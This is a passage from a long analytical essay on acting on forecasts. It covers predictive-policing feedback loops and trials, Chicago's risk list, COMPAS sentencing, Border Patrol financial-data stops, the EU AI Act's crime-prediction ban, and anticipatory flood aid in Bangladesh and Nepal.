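| Share of patrols sent to B | Finds in A | Finds in B | B's share of finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 47.6 | 57.6 | 54.8% |
| 54.8% | 45.2 | 60.2 | 57.1% |
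| 90% | 10 | 99 | 90.8% |

The first round gives the right answer, but the second goes wrong because the model attributes all of B's extra finds to its slightly higher crime rate, when some come from its extra patrols. After about 23 rounds, B gets 90% of the patrols, though its crime rate has never been more than a tenth higher than A's.

Ensign and colleagues prove that in their own version B's share of patrols eventually reaches 100%, but this can take a very long time. If the department never drops a record and each district starts with ten, B would on average reach 90% only after hundreds of billions of finds, because each new find matters less as the records pile up. Real systems drop old records, which makes the loop much faster. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug use in the two parts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. The busier area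 should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all of them.

Old records can also distort patrols when the true crime rates are equal. If A starts with 30 recorded crimes and B with 10, A will on average keep three quarters of the patrols indefinitely, because the department never collects the evidence that would correct the initial imbalance.

A department that only wanted to find as much crime as possible would be right to send everyone to B, where officers find slightly more per visit. But it couldn't conclude from the resulting records that A has almost no crime.

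### Discounting finds from heavily patrolled areas

Ensign and colleagues propose keeping each crime the officer finds in the data with a probability equal to the share of visits that went to the other district. Suppose B gets 900 of 1,000 visits, and the officer finds 99 crimes there and 10 in A. The department keeps 10% of the crimes found in B and 90% of those found in A, which leaves 9.9 and 9 on average. B's share is then 52.4%, the same as it would be if both districts got equal visits.

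This throws away more than four fifths of the data. Ensign and colleagues note that giving less weight to finds from districts that police visit more often would achieve the same thing. Dividing each district's finds by its share of patrols gives 99/0.9 = 110 for B and 10/0.1 = 100 for A, again the right ratio.

The correction works on the software's input data, so a department could use it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's published algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs. The uncorrected forecasts swung widely and did not settle at the true ratio of crime, while the corrected ones stayed noisy but varied around roughly the right value.

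However, the method assumes that an officer is equally likely to notice a given crime in either district. If officers search more people on each visit to B, they will find more there for the same amount of crime, and adjusting for the number of visits won't correct this. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when recorded crime doesn't track true crime.

### Why victims' reports feed the loop less

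Someone whose car has been stolen will usually call the police whether or not a patrol was nearby. Reports like this keep arriving from districts that officers rarely visit, so they limit how far the records can drift. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derive for a mixture of reports and patrol finds gives these results for the districts with 10% and 11% crime rates:

| Weight on patrol finds | Weight on residents' reports | B's long-run share of patrols |
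|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.6% |
| 0% | 100% | 52.4% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the runaway result, and an equal weight nearly removes the error. The error is larger when the districts' crime rates differ more. With equal weights and crime rates of 15% in B and 5% in the other district, B would get 82% of patrols instead of the correct 75%.

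These figures are based on the assumption that residents report crime equally often everywhere, which they don't. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), which describes the method behind a news investigation, cites official American figures showing that 41% of victims of violent crime had reported it to the police, and that white victims were less likely to report it than Black or Hispanic victims. A model trained on reports will reproduce such differences, but its forecasts won't necessarily make them worse.

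Patrols can also reduce crime reports. If officers deter burglars, residents of the patrolled squares report fewer burglaries, and the model lowers its forecast there. The forecast is then self-defeating, and the software may move patrols away from a place where they were preventing burglaries.

### Oakland's drug arrests

Drug offences are poorly suited to this kind of forecasting because there is seldom a victim to call the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared Oakland's 2010 drug arrests with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other places.

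Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent police to places that were already over-represented in the records. It would have subjected Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

Biased records alone are enough to produce that result, without any feedback. To study the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed in each targeted square and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The gap between its forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares then grew steadily.

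Critics questioned whether the estimates of drug use were accurate. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a reply from the human rights research group HRDAG, points out that the loop does not depend on those estimates, because extra finds in targeted places would make even representative data unrepresentative. This is true, but the 20% was an assumption, and no officers patrolled according to these forecasts. The study shows that the algorithm would amplify any extra finds. Field evidence is needed to show how many a real patrol produces.

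### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler and colleagues ran their trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst each selected 20 squares per shift, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The maps looked the same, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days.

The algorithm forecast crime better than the analyst did. In one division, Mohler and colleagues tested each method on days when officers were using the other's map, so that patrols would not distort the comparison. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of the relevant crimes and the analyst's 2.1%, while randomly chosen squares would have contained about 1%. Much of this advantage may have come from repeatedly choosing places with long-standing problems. On average, 97% of the algorithm's squares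 were the same the next day, compared with 27% of the analyst's. The simpler hot-spot maps used for comparison counted crimes over only three or seven days, so these results don't show whether a simple count of the past year's crimes would have done as well.

The evidence that the forecasts reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues report a 7.4% reduction at average patrol levels, or 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week. They got this figure by comparing days on which officers spent more or less time in the squares the algorithm selected. The trial randomised the maps but not the patrol time. Officers have more time to patrol on quiet days, so low crime could have caused some of the extra patrolling.

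Random assignment allows a more direct comparison. In the Foothill division, 346 of the targeted crimes occurred on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. Chance variation could easily hide a modest benefit, since a 4% difference in Foothill would be only about 14 crimes. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later conceded in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the results were too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

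Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on days when the algorithm directed patrols with arrests on days when analysts did. They found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests, and the total number in each division was about the same or slightly lower with the algorithm. This is evidence against the fear that the forecasts would make arrests more unequal, but any bias common to both methods would not show up in the comparison. The comparison also leaves out stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

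Brantingham and colleagues also found about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's squares as in the analysts' squares. They attribute this to the higher crime rate there, since arrests per recorded crime were similar or lower. But patrols could raise both arrests and recorded crime, leaving that ratio unchanged. The extra arrests did not start a feedback loop like the one in Oakland, because the model used reports of burglary and vehicle crime, not arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or focus on offences where officers have more discretion.

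### No clear benefit in Shreveport

RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) describes a 2012 trial by police in Shreveport, Louisiana. Three districts received maps of blocks with a high predicted risk of property crime over the next month, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the trial tested what the forecasts added to extra policing.

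RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. Six districts are too few to detect a modest effect, and the police did not follow the plan closely. The monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy never took place, and the hours officers spent on the programme fell by more than 60% over the trial.

Two of the forecast districts, under a single command, did have 35% less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months. They had also assigned more officers and used different tactics, including interviewing neighbours after a crime, so no one can tell whether the maps made any difference. The improvement did not last. The predicted hot spots changed so little that analysts needed to run the model only once a month. RAND doubted that departments needed a predictive model when they could simply map past crimes.

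### Forecasts that police mostly ignored

A fair test of accuracy needs places where nobody acts on the forecast. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, paid for forecasts from PredPol (later renamed Geolitica), but officials told The Markup that they rarely if ever used the forecasts to direct patrols. The Markup compared the forecasts with crime reports from February to December 2018, leaving out the few predicted locations that an officer had visited during the forecast period.

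Wired's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), published jointly with The Markup, reported that fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 forecasts matched a reported crime in type, time and place. The success rate was about 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

The low base rate explains much of these poor figures. Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in that period, while the software made 80 forecasts a day. Even if every crime had matched a forecast, only about 1.4% of the forecasts would have been right, setting aside overlapping boxes. The share of crimes anticipated is a better measure of the software's skill, and it was 34 of 336, or 10%. A police chief in Illinois whose department had used the software wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

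The low success rate matters when deciding whether to act. Mohler and colleagues put the total cost of a burglary at $6,676. The 10,141 forecasts matched eight burglaries, so a patrol certain to prevent any burglary in its box would save about $5 on average. Twenty minutes of police time costs more than that, so the patrol would be worthwhile only if the officers had nothing else to do or their presence brought other benefits.

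In Plainfield, officers happened to visit 44 of the boxes with a forecast of robbery or assault, and no such crime followed in any of them. At a success rate of 0.6%, the expected number of these crimes in 44 boxes would be only about 0.25 even if nobody patrolled them. A department could easily mistake this result for perfect deterrence.

The feedback loop occurs only if officers follow the forecasts, and Plainfield may not be the only place where they didn't. In an earlier investigation, The Markup compared forecasts with arrests in 11 American jurisdictions. Arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day, so there is little sign that the forecasts changed daily arrests. The investigation also examined forecasts for 38 jurisdictions and found that the software disproportionately directed police to neighbourhoods with more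 low-income, Black and Latino residents.

### Britain's planned crime map

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product.

In August 2025 the UK government asked developers for a more ambitious system, a real-time map of England and Wales that would predict where knife crime is likely and detect early signs of anti-social behaviour. The proposed data include criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders, and would come from police, councils and social services. *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, from the national research funding agency UKRI, adds theft and violence against women and girls to the list of crimes and gives 2030 as the target for a regional and national map.

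The map was still in development in mid-2026. In January, Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reported that the government had invested £4 million and expected the first prototypes by April. UKRI has since made building the national map the second phase of the project, according to *UKRI launch a £50m research and innovation programme*. In June, Sampson, a former surveillance camera commissioner, wrote in *Crime mapping in the AI era* that the new displays were still "being worked up".

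The government is expanding police use of AI more generally. In June 2026, the Home Office announced a national centre with £75 million over three years (*PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*). Its first-year priorities include digital evidence, deepfakes and stolen tools. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026), the centre will keep a register of AI systems that police use, including how forces checked that each tool was reliable before deploying it.

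The risk of a feedback loop will differ among the crimes on the map because their records come from different sources. Theft records come largely from victims. Records of knife possession depend more on whom officers search, and records of known offenders' behaviour depend partly on whom police were already watching. Developers would need to know which records came from patrols before applying a correction like the one Ensign and colleagues propose.

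A police force could test the map before any officer uses it, as Mohler and colleagues did with their algorithm in two divisions of Kent Police in early 2013. The algorithm and an analyst both made daily forecasts for 58 days, and patrols received neither set. The map squares flagged by the algorithm contained 9.8% of the relevant crimes in one division and 6.8% in the other, while the analyst's contained 6.8% and 4.0%.

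## Restricting people for what a model predicts they will do

Britain's planned crime map would draw on the behaviour of known offenders, but it would show places rather than people. Police and courts in the United States have gone further, using forecasts about named people to decide whom to watch, stop or imprison. An error about a person is harder to discover than a badly placed patrol, and that person suffers most of the harm.

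### How an error about one person gets locked in

Suppose two men each carry a little cannabis one day in ten. A model flags one of them, so police search him 20 times a year and the other man twice. They will find cannabis on the flagged man about twice a year and on the other about once in five years. The records used to train a later model will show ten times as many offences for the flagged man, though the two behave identically. Patrols can create the same loop for a whole district, but burglary victims' reports partly correct it. The two men's records get no such correction, because nobody reports that a man was not carrying drugs.

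A lost opportunity can have the same effect. Someone refused bail may lose their job while in custody, and being unemployed may then count as a sign of risk in their next assessment.

The person also has no good way to contest the forecast. They can't offer an alibi, as they could if accused of a past crime, because the predicted crime hasn't happened yet. If they are free and stay out of trouble, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the scrutiny may have deterred them. If they are in prison, they can't show that they would have stayed out of trouble.

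### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013, Chicago's police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List, which was meant to help prevent gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. The first version of the model counted a person's links to homicide victims over the past five years, giving recent links more weight. A person had a first-degree link if they had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if they had been arrested with someone who had a first-degree link. The model's estimate of risk rose faster with each additional link, and for some people it reached thousands of times the general public's risk. This was probably more an artefact of the formula than a real estimate, so the developers capped the figure at "500+".

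The police planned to list everyone with the maximum score and the 20 highest scorers in each district, but an operations centre changed some of the names on the list based on its own intelligence.

Although the model predicted who would be killed rather than who would kill, the police treated the people on the list as "persons of interest". Headquarters gave district commanders no specific guidance on what to do about them. Most commanders told officers to visit them or to make contact if they noticed them. In one district, the commander or a deputy went with someone from a non-profit group to warn listed people, or their families, of the danger. In more than two thirds of the police management presentations that Saunders and colleagues observed, nobody mentioned the list.

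The figures for the following year show how a model can rank people well and still say little about any one of them:

| Group | Approximate size | Killed within a year | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Other past arrestees linked to a homicide victim | 17,750 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Past arrestees with no such link | 855,500 | 253 | 0.03% |
| Residents with no criminal record | 2 million or more | 85 | under 0.005% |

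People on the list were over 20 times as likely to be killed as people with past arrests but no links. But 423 of the 426 people on the list survived the year, and 402 of the city's 405 victims were not on it.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the list made a difference by comparing the people on it with others who had links to homicide victims, weighted to match the listed people on age, arrests and earlier police contact. People on the list were no less likely to be killed or shot, but police recorded more encounters with them and were 2.9 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting. Homicides fell across the city, but they had started falling before the list came out.

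This last estimate is imprecise because it depends on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. Its standard error is compatible with anything from about 1.2 to 6.7 times. Saunders and colleagues doubt that the extra attention made anyone more violent. The police gave them a simpler explanation, that officers looked to the list for possible suspects after a shooting.

Saunders and colleagues allow that the list may have helped to solve crimes, if those officers arrested the right people. But because those officers used the list, an arrest is not independent evidence that the forecast was right. Later versions of the model predicted whether someone would be either the victim or the offender in a shooting. Its developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which means about seven in ten were not. In the pilot, 6.8% of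 listed people had been shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. Some of the apparent improvement could have come from officers checking the list first.

### How a score became part of the record

The programme soon covered far more than 426 people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that nearly 400,000 had a score by July 2018, because the model scored everyone police had arrested in a four-year period. The scores therefore covered people arrested for minor, non-violent offences but not shooting victims who had never been arrested.

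Later versions of the model used a person's age at their latest arrest, how often they had been a victim of violence, and their arrests for violent and weapons offences. An arrest counted even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read. A high score could lead to an official warning. Under a police order, people who had been warned could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, so an arrest that never led to a conviction could make a later charge more serious.

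The department left the scores unchanged from August 2016 to January 2019, so staying out of trouble did not lower a person's score. Expiry dates would have removed some of these flags.

Many officers misunderstood what the scores meant. Police had confirmed that about 16% of the people with a score were gang members, but one district commander put the figure at about 95%, and an intelligence officer said all of them were. Senior staff also told the Inspector General's office that no outside agency had access to the scores, but the county sheriff was already using them and prosecutors sometimes received them.

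The department used the score to help choose people for a programme that put them in touch with social services, and may also have used it to help choose others for one that sought to "detain, convict, and incarcerate" repeat offenders. These uses call for different action thresholds, because a false alarm in the first programme leads to an unwanted visit, while one in the second could lead to years in prison.

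Chicago ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. Practical difficulties seem to have contributed. The department had no plan to run the model without the grant or the university team that built it, and had not obtained the algorithm from that team. Nobody had evaluated versions two to five of the model either, although the department said it was already using the fifth when RAND published its study of the first.

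### Sentences that may cause reoffending

Courts use forecasts after a conviction, when a judge decides between prison and probation. Many American courts receive a score for the defendant's risk of reoffending. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, argue that such a score can help cause the crime it predicts. A high score makes a prison sentence more likely, and prison can make a person more likely to offend afterwards.

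The paper illustrates this with Terrell, a fictional 18-year-old with no criminal record whom police arrest for a drug offence. A tool rates him high-risk, so the judge rules out probation and gives him the maximum of five years. In prison, a cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man who owes the gang money. The tool's developers would count its forecast as correct.

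Khosrowi and van Basshuysen illustrate the first step, from score to sentence, with the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. A report to the court included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, with a warning not to use them to decide on probation or the severity of the sentence. The judge nevertheless mentioned them when ruling out probation. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the court said it would have imposed the same one without the scores. But Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point out that a low score might still have led to a lighter sentence. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores as one factor among many.

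The evidence for the second step comes largely from studies comparing similar defendants who did and did not go to prison, and from some studies of short pretrial detention. Plausible reasons for an effect include lost jobs and housing, broken family ties and contact with other offenders. The comparisons are not conclusive, because judges may imprison people who seem more dangerous in ways the records don't show. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen aim to show that a defendant's score could cause a crime and that the usual checks would miss it, but they don't identify a real case.

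The usual check is whether people with high scores reoffend more often. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine that judges used to imprison people with blue hair more often than others, though hair colour has nothing to do with crime. To add some numbers, suppose 30% of people reoffend after probation and 45% after prison, whatever their hair colour, and half of defendants have blue hair.

| | Reoffending, blue hair | Reoffending, other hair |
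|---|---|---|
| Judges imprison 80% of blue-haired defendants and 20% of others | 42% | 33% |
| A tool leads them to imprison all blue-haired defendants and no others | 45% | 30% |
| Everyone gets probation | 30% | 30% |

A tool developer who studies the old records will find that blue hair predicts reoffending. Once courts follow the tool, the gap grows from 9 to 15 percentage points and the tool appears more accurate, but the total number of people who go to prison or reoffend does not change.

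### What developers and judges would have to show

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want developers to provide a separate forecast for each possible sentence. In the example, every defendant would have a 30% risk of reoffending after probation and a 45% risk after prison, so hair colour would no longer affect the forecast. Other features, such as membership of a violent extremist group, might still predict reoffending whatever the sentence. If the forecast is about the same for every sentence, a judge has more reason to trust that it reflects the defendant and not the effects of prison.

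Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call the general requirement "explainability-in-context". Developers would have to explain how the software calculates a score, how the score affects sentences, and how those sentences affect later crime. Judges would have to consider these effects before sentencing, and defence lawyers could use the separate forecasts to challenge a score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen knew of no tool that met this standard. The makers of COMPAS said an earlier British score had strongly influenced their work, and the creators of that score had stated that it did not account for the effect of the sentence.

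As with models of medical treatment, past records may not support such forecasts, because courts may always have imprisoned a certain kind of offender.

Judges without scores also make forecasts. A judge who thinks a defendant looks dangerous may impose a long sentence that does just as much damage. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen accept this, and add that a forecast in a judge's head is harder to examine than one from a tool. Judges are probably also less consistent, since two of them can disagree about the same defendant, while a tool gives the same score whenever it receives the same information. In their review of earlier research, Saunders and colleagues describe statistical methods as more reliable and valid than the subjective assessments they replaced.

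This is a strong argument against simply going back to unaided judgement. But consistency can also make a shared mistake harder to find. If judges disagree about whether blue hair is a sign of risk, some blue-haired defendants will get probation, and their records will show that they reoffend no more than anyone else. Courts won't have those records if every judge follows a tool that recommends against probation for blue-haired defendants.

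Khosrowi and van Basshuysen say that developers and users are currently failing in their duties, but they do not ask courts to stop using the tools in the meantime. That position is defensible only if the scores do no more harm than the judgements they replace, and the usual accuracy checks cannot show this.

### Traffic stops based on financial data

Unlike Loomis, who knew that he had a score, some drivers in the United States have been stopped because of forecasts they knew nothing about. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, described a network of cameras that records number plates across much of the country. An algorithm flags unusual journeys, and federal agents can then ask local police to stop the car. The officer finds a traffic offence to justify the stop (one Texas deputy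 testified that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for") and doesn't mention the tip.

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol had Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which use financial data to select drivers. One team's work led to a stop in Montana, where the officer told the driver, Kyle Olson, that something was obstructing his number plate. A government document Olson received during his court case showed that a Border Patrol agent had tipped off the state police. According to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, the agent had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity".

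The reports do not establish whether a statistical model flagged Olson or the agent reviewed his records without one. Either way, this was a prediction about someone nobody suspected of a specific crime. Border Patrol would not say what financial activity it monitors or whether it had a warrant, but it said its work complied with the law and with privacy and oversight requirements.

Police found cannabis in Olson's car, and prosecutors charged him with possession and driving under the influence. In WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an interviewer suggested to Joseph Cox, who reported the story for 404 Media, that some listeners would conclude the method had worked. Cox called this a fair criticism but pointed out that police had also searched innocent people.

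One successful search is little evidence of how often the method succeeds. Courts mainly see the cases in which officers find something, and Olson's case came to light because prosecutors charged him. Sheriff's deputies in Texas held another driver, Alek Schott, for more than an hour after a similar tip about an overnight business trip, and found nothing. One deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". A former agent told Tau and Burke that his searches found contraband 85% of the time, while an official from another area knew of no seizures based on number-plate patterns alone. Nobody can tell which account is typical without a count of all the stops.

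A search that finds nothing illegal can still lead to an arrest record. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a delivery truck through Texas when police stopped him at Border Patrol's request. He was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers, and an officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. Prosecutors never charged him, but his employer estimated the legal costs at $20,000. A model that counts arrests without convictions, as Chicago's did, could flag him as more suspicious because of this arrest. Border Patrol picked out Olson partly because of his criminal history.

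### An invented match in Birmingham

In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, advised Aston Villa football club not to sell tickets to fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match on 6 November. The group, which brings together the city council, police and other bodies, acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police. The police feared protests and football violence, partly because of disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam a year earlier.

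Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the police's case in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. He listed eight inaccuracies in a written police report to the group. One was a reference to a November 2023 match in Britain between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. An officer or staff member told the inspectors that the reference came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot.

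The chief constable first told MPs that the force had not used AI and that the error came from a Google search. He later apologised and confirmed that Copilot was the source, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

Police officers predicted violence, and the chatbot supplied a false claim about the past. The invented match appeared only in a report dated 24 October, eight days after the group had advised the ban, so it can't have caused the original decision. But the group had asked for the report so that it could reconsider the ban from scratch, and the false claim could have influenced that second decision.

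AI was also not the main source of the errors Cooke identified. The police report said that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200. It also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's case, because it gave too much weight to evidence that supported its view of the fans. He found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation. Some of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, which might have checked it.

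Because the visiting fans were absent, nobody can say whether they would have caused trouble, so the quality of the evidence beforehand matters more. In its full report, the inspectorate tells chief constables to introduce robust checks on any intelligence or risk assessment prepared with AI (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026). In August 2026, the police watchdog said it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable and four others (IOPC, 2026).

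### The presumption of innocence

The presumption of innocence is one objection to restricting people on the basis of forecasts, even accurate ones, because it requires the state to prove that someone has committed an offence before punishing them. A forecast is not evidence that they have. If a government locked up a group of people, 90% of whom would go on to offend, it would be punishing one in ten for a crime they would never commit and the rest for crimes they had not yet committed.

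However, the principle does not rule out every use of a forecast. A sentencing court has already established guilt, and the forecast affects only its choice among lawful sentences. Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of punishment. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen note that a purely retributive theory excludes forecasts, because the sentence should reflect only the crime, while theories that consider consequences allow them.

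Supporters of forecasts in policing argue that officers have to choose where to direct their attention, and that a judge will review the case before any punishment. Saunders and colleagues cite this argument and reply that courts had not reviewed the use of predictions to single people out for scrutiny. Extra scrutiny can escape review when no charge follows. Police never charged Schott, so he had to sue to get the stop before a judge.

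### What the European Union forbids

The EU's AI Act turns part of this principle into law. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* describes the aim as judging people on their actual behaviour rather than on AI predictions.

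The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, as long as that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Police can also use systems that predict offending or reoffending from more than profiling, personality traits or past criminal behaviour, but the Act regulates these as high-risk. The ban covers only forecasts about individuals, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary map of where burglaries are likely.

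The law firm Wiggin cites an example from the guidelines of a presumably illegal system, in which police predict criminal behaviour from only age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. According to DLA Piper (2025), the ban can also cover private companies, including companies that work on behalf of the police or predict people's crimes to meet legal duties, such as those on money laundering.

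None of the cases above took place in the EU, but whether Article 5(1)(d) would cover them depends on their details. Chicago's first model predicted who would be killed, so it would seem to fall outside a ban on predicting who will commit a crime. Later versions also predicted offenders, mostly from age and police records, and would be much harder to defend. A tool like COMPAS might be lawful if it relied on enough other information. A police force that stopped drivers only because software found their spending suspicious would probably break the rule, while one that already had evidence of a particular drug shipment might not. The Birmingham ban would fall outside the article because the chatbot did not assess anyone's risk of offending.

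The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and regulators must assess each case separately. About a year after the ban took effect, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (Future of Privacy Forum) reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. No case under the crime-prediction ban appears to have become public since then, so the meaning of "solely" remains untested.

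## Sending aid before the predicted harm

Acting early is easiest to defend when the action is aid and waiting causes harm. After severe floods in Bangladesh in 2019, cash from the United Nations' emergency fund took 100 days to reach households. In July 2020, the UN World Food Programme (WFP) paid 23,434 very poor households along the Jamuna River, most of them before the water peaked where they lived. The WFP could pay this early because a forecast had crossed a threshold that agencies had agreed on beforehand.

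Aid agencies call sending aid before a predicted harm "anticipatory action". It needs a trigger based on a forecast, a plan for who will get what, and money that donors have already committed. The World Food Programme (WFP) reports that in 2024 its programme covered 6.2 million people in 43 countries, and that it activated plans 13 times, bringing help to 1.3 million people.

### How a flood forecast releases money

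The 2020 trigger had two stages and depended on a single river gauge, at Bahadurabad. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh* describes the first stage, and *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The forecasts came from GloFAS, the European Commission's global system, and from Bangladesh's own flood centre.

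| Stage | Condition at the gauge | Lead time | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | More than a 50% chance, over three days, that the flow will pass 100,000 cubic metres a second, a level expected once in five years | 10 days | Met on 4 July. Agencies received funds and WFP phoned households to check their details |
| Activation | Water level 0.85 metres above the government's danger level of 19.5 metres | 5 days | Met on 11 July. First payments went out on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak |

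The UN's relief chief had approved the plan on 26 June, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. So nobody had to argue while the river rose about whether the forecast was convincing enough.

If the forecast probabilities are calibrated, the 50% threshold means that at most half of all readiness alerts will be false. A similar trigger in Nepal uses 70%, which lowers the maximum to 30%. Tolerating many false alerts makes sense at this stage because each one leads only to some phone calls and preparation, and the cash is held until the second forecast. The Centre for Humanitarian Data describes how analysts chose the thresholds by comparing the models' past predictions with what the river then did.

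If no flood comes after the second stage, poor families keep enough money for about two weeks of food. Pople and colleagues argue that this still does some good. They also call the Bangladeshi forecasts very accurate, but the chart they cite covers only the summer of 2020, when there was a flood. A proper false alarm rate would also have to include years without one.

Agencies can at least work out that rate, because handing out cash doesn't affect the river's level. They can check the forecast against the river gauge even after everyone has acted on it. Such a check is rarely possible after sending a patrol or withdrawing a ventilator, because those actions can change the outcome that was forecast.

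Flash floods are harder to forecast than the slow rise of a large river. Before an activation in north-eastern Bangladesh in April 2026, WFP checked rainfall forecasts as well as river levels to reduce the risk of a false alarm.

### What the 2020 payments did

Pople and colleagues could not assign the payments at random during an emergency. But WFP had time to hire only one mobile-money company, bKash, so it paid the households on its lists that had a working bKash account and left out the rest. This created a comparison group in the same villages. Ten to 12 weeks after the payments, interviewers phoned 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had left out.

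| Outcome | Left out | Selected for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Household moved livestock to safety before the peak | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last row shows the largest effect but probably has the weakest evidence, since it comes from a smaller survey that asked people five months later what they remembered. At three months, Pople and colleagues found no clear effect on adults' diets, borrowing, money from relatives or hours of paid work. By five months, the differences in life satisfaction and children's meals had disappeared because the other households had recovered. Adults in the paid households were eating better by then, but it is hard to see why that benefit would appear only at five months.

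People who keep a payment account working may also cope better with floods. The paid group had slightly more schooling. Among people with no schooling, Pople and colleagues found similar gains in welfare, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant.

The study also compares cash with no cash, so it provides little evidence about timing. In an earlier version, *The importance of being early*, Pople and colleagues concluded that acting one day earlier near the peak improves welfare. In the published article, they describe this result as exploratory because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

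### The same money, earlier or later

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of aid in randomised trials covering 138 villages in Nepal in 2022 and 300 in Bangladesh in 2024. Within each country, households received the same amount whenever they were paid, about $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. In Bangladesh, the early group was paid two days before the flood peaked, a second group about a month after the peak, and a third about two months after it. Nepal had only an early group and one that waited about six weeks.

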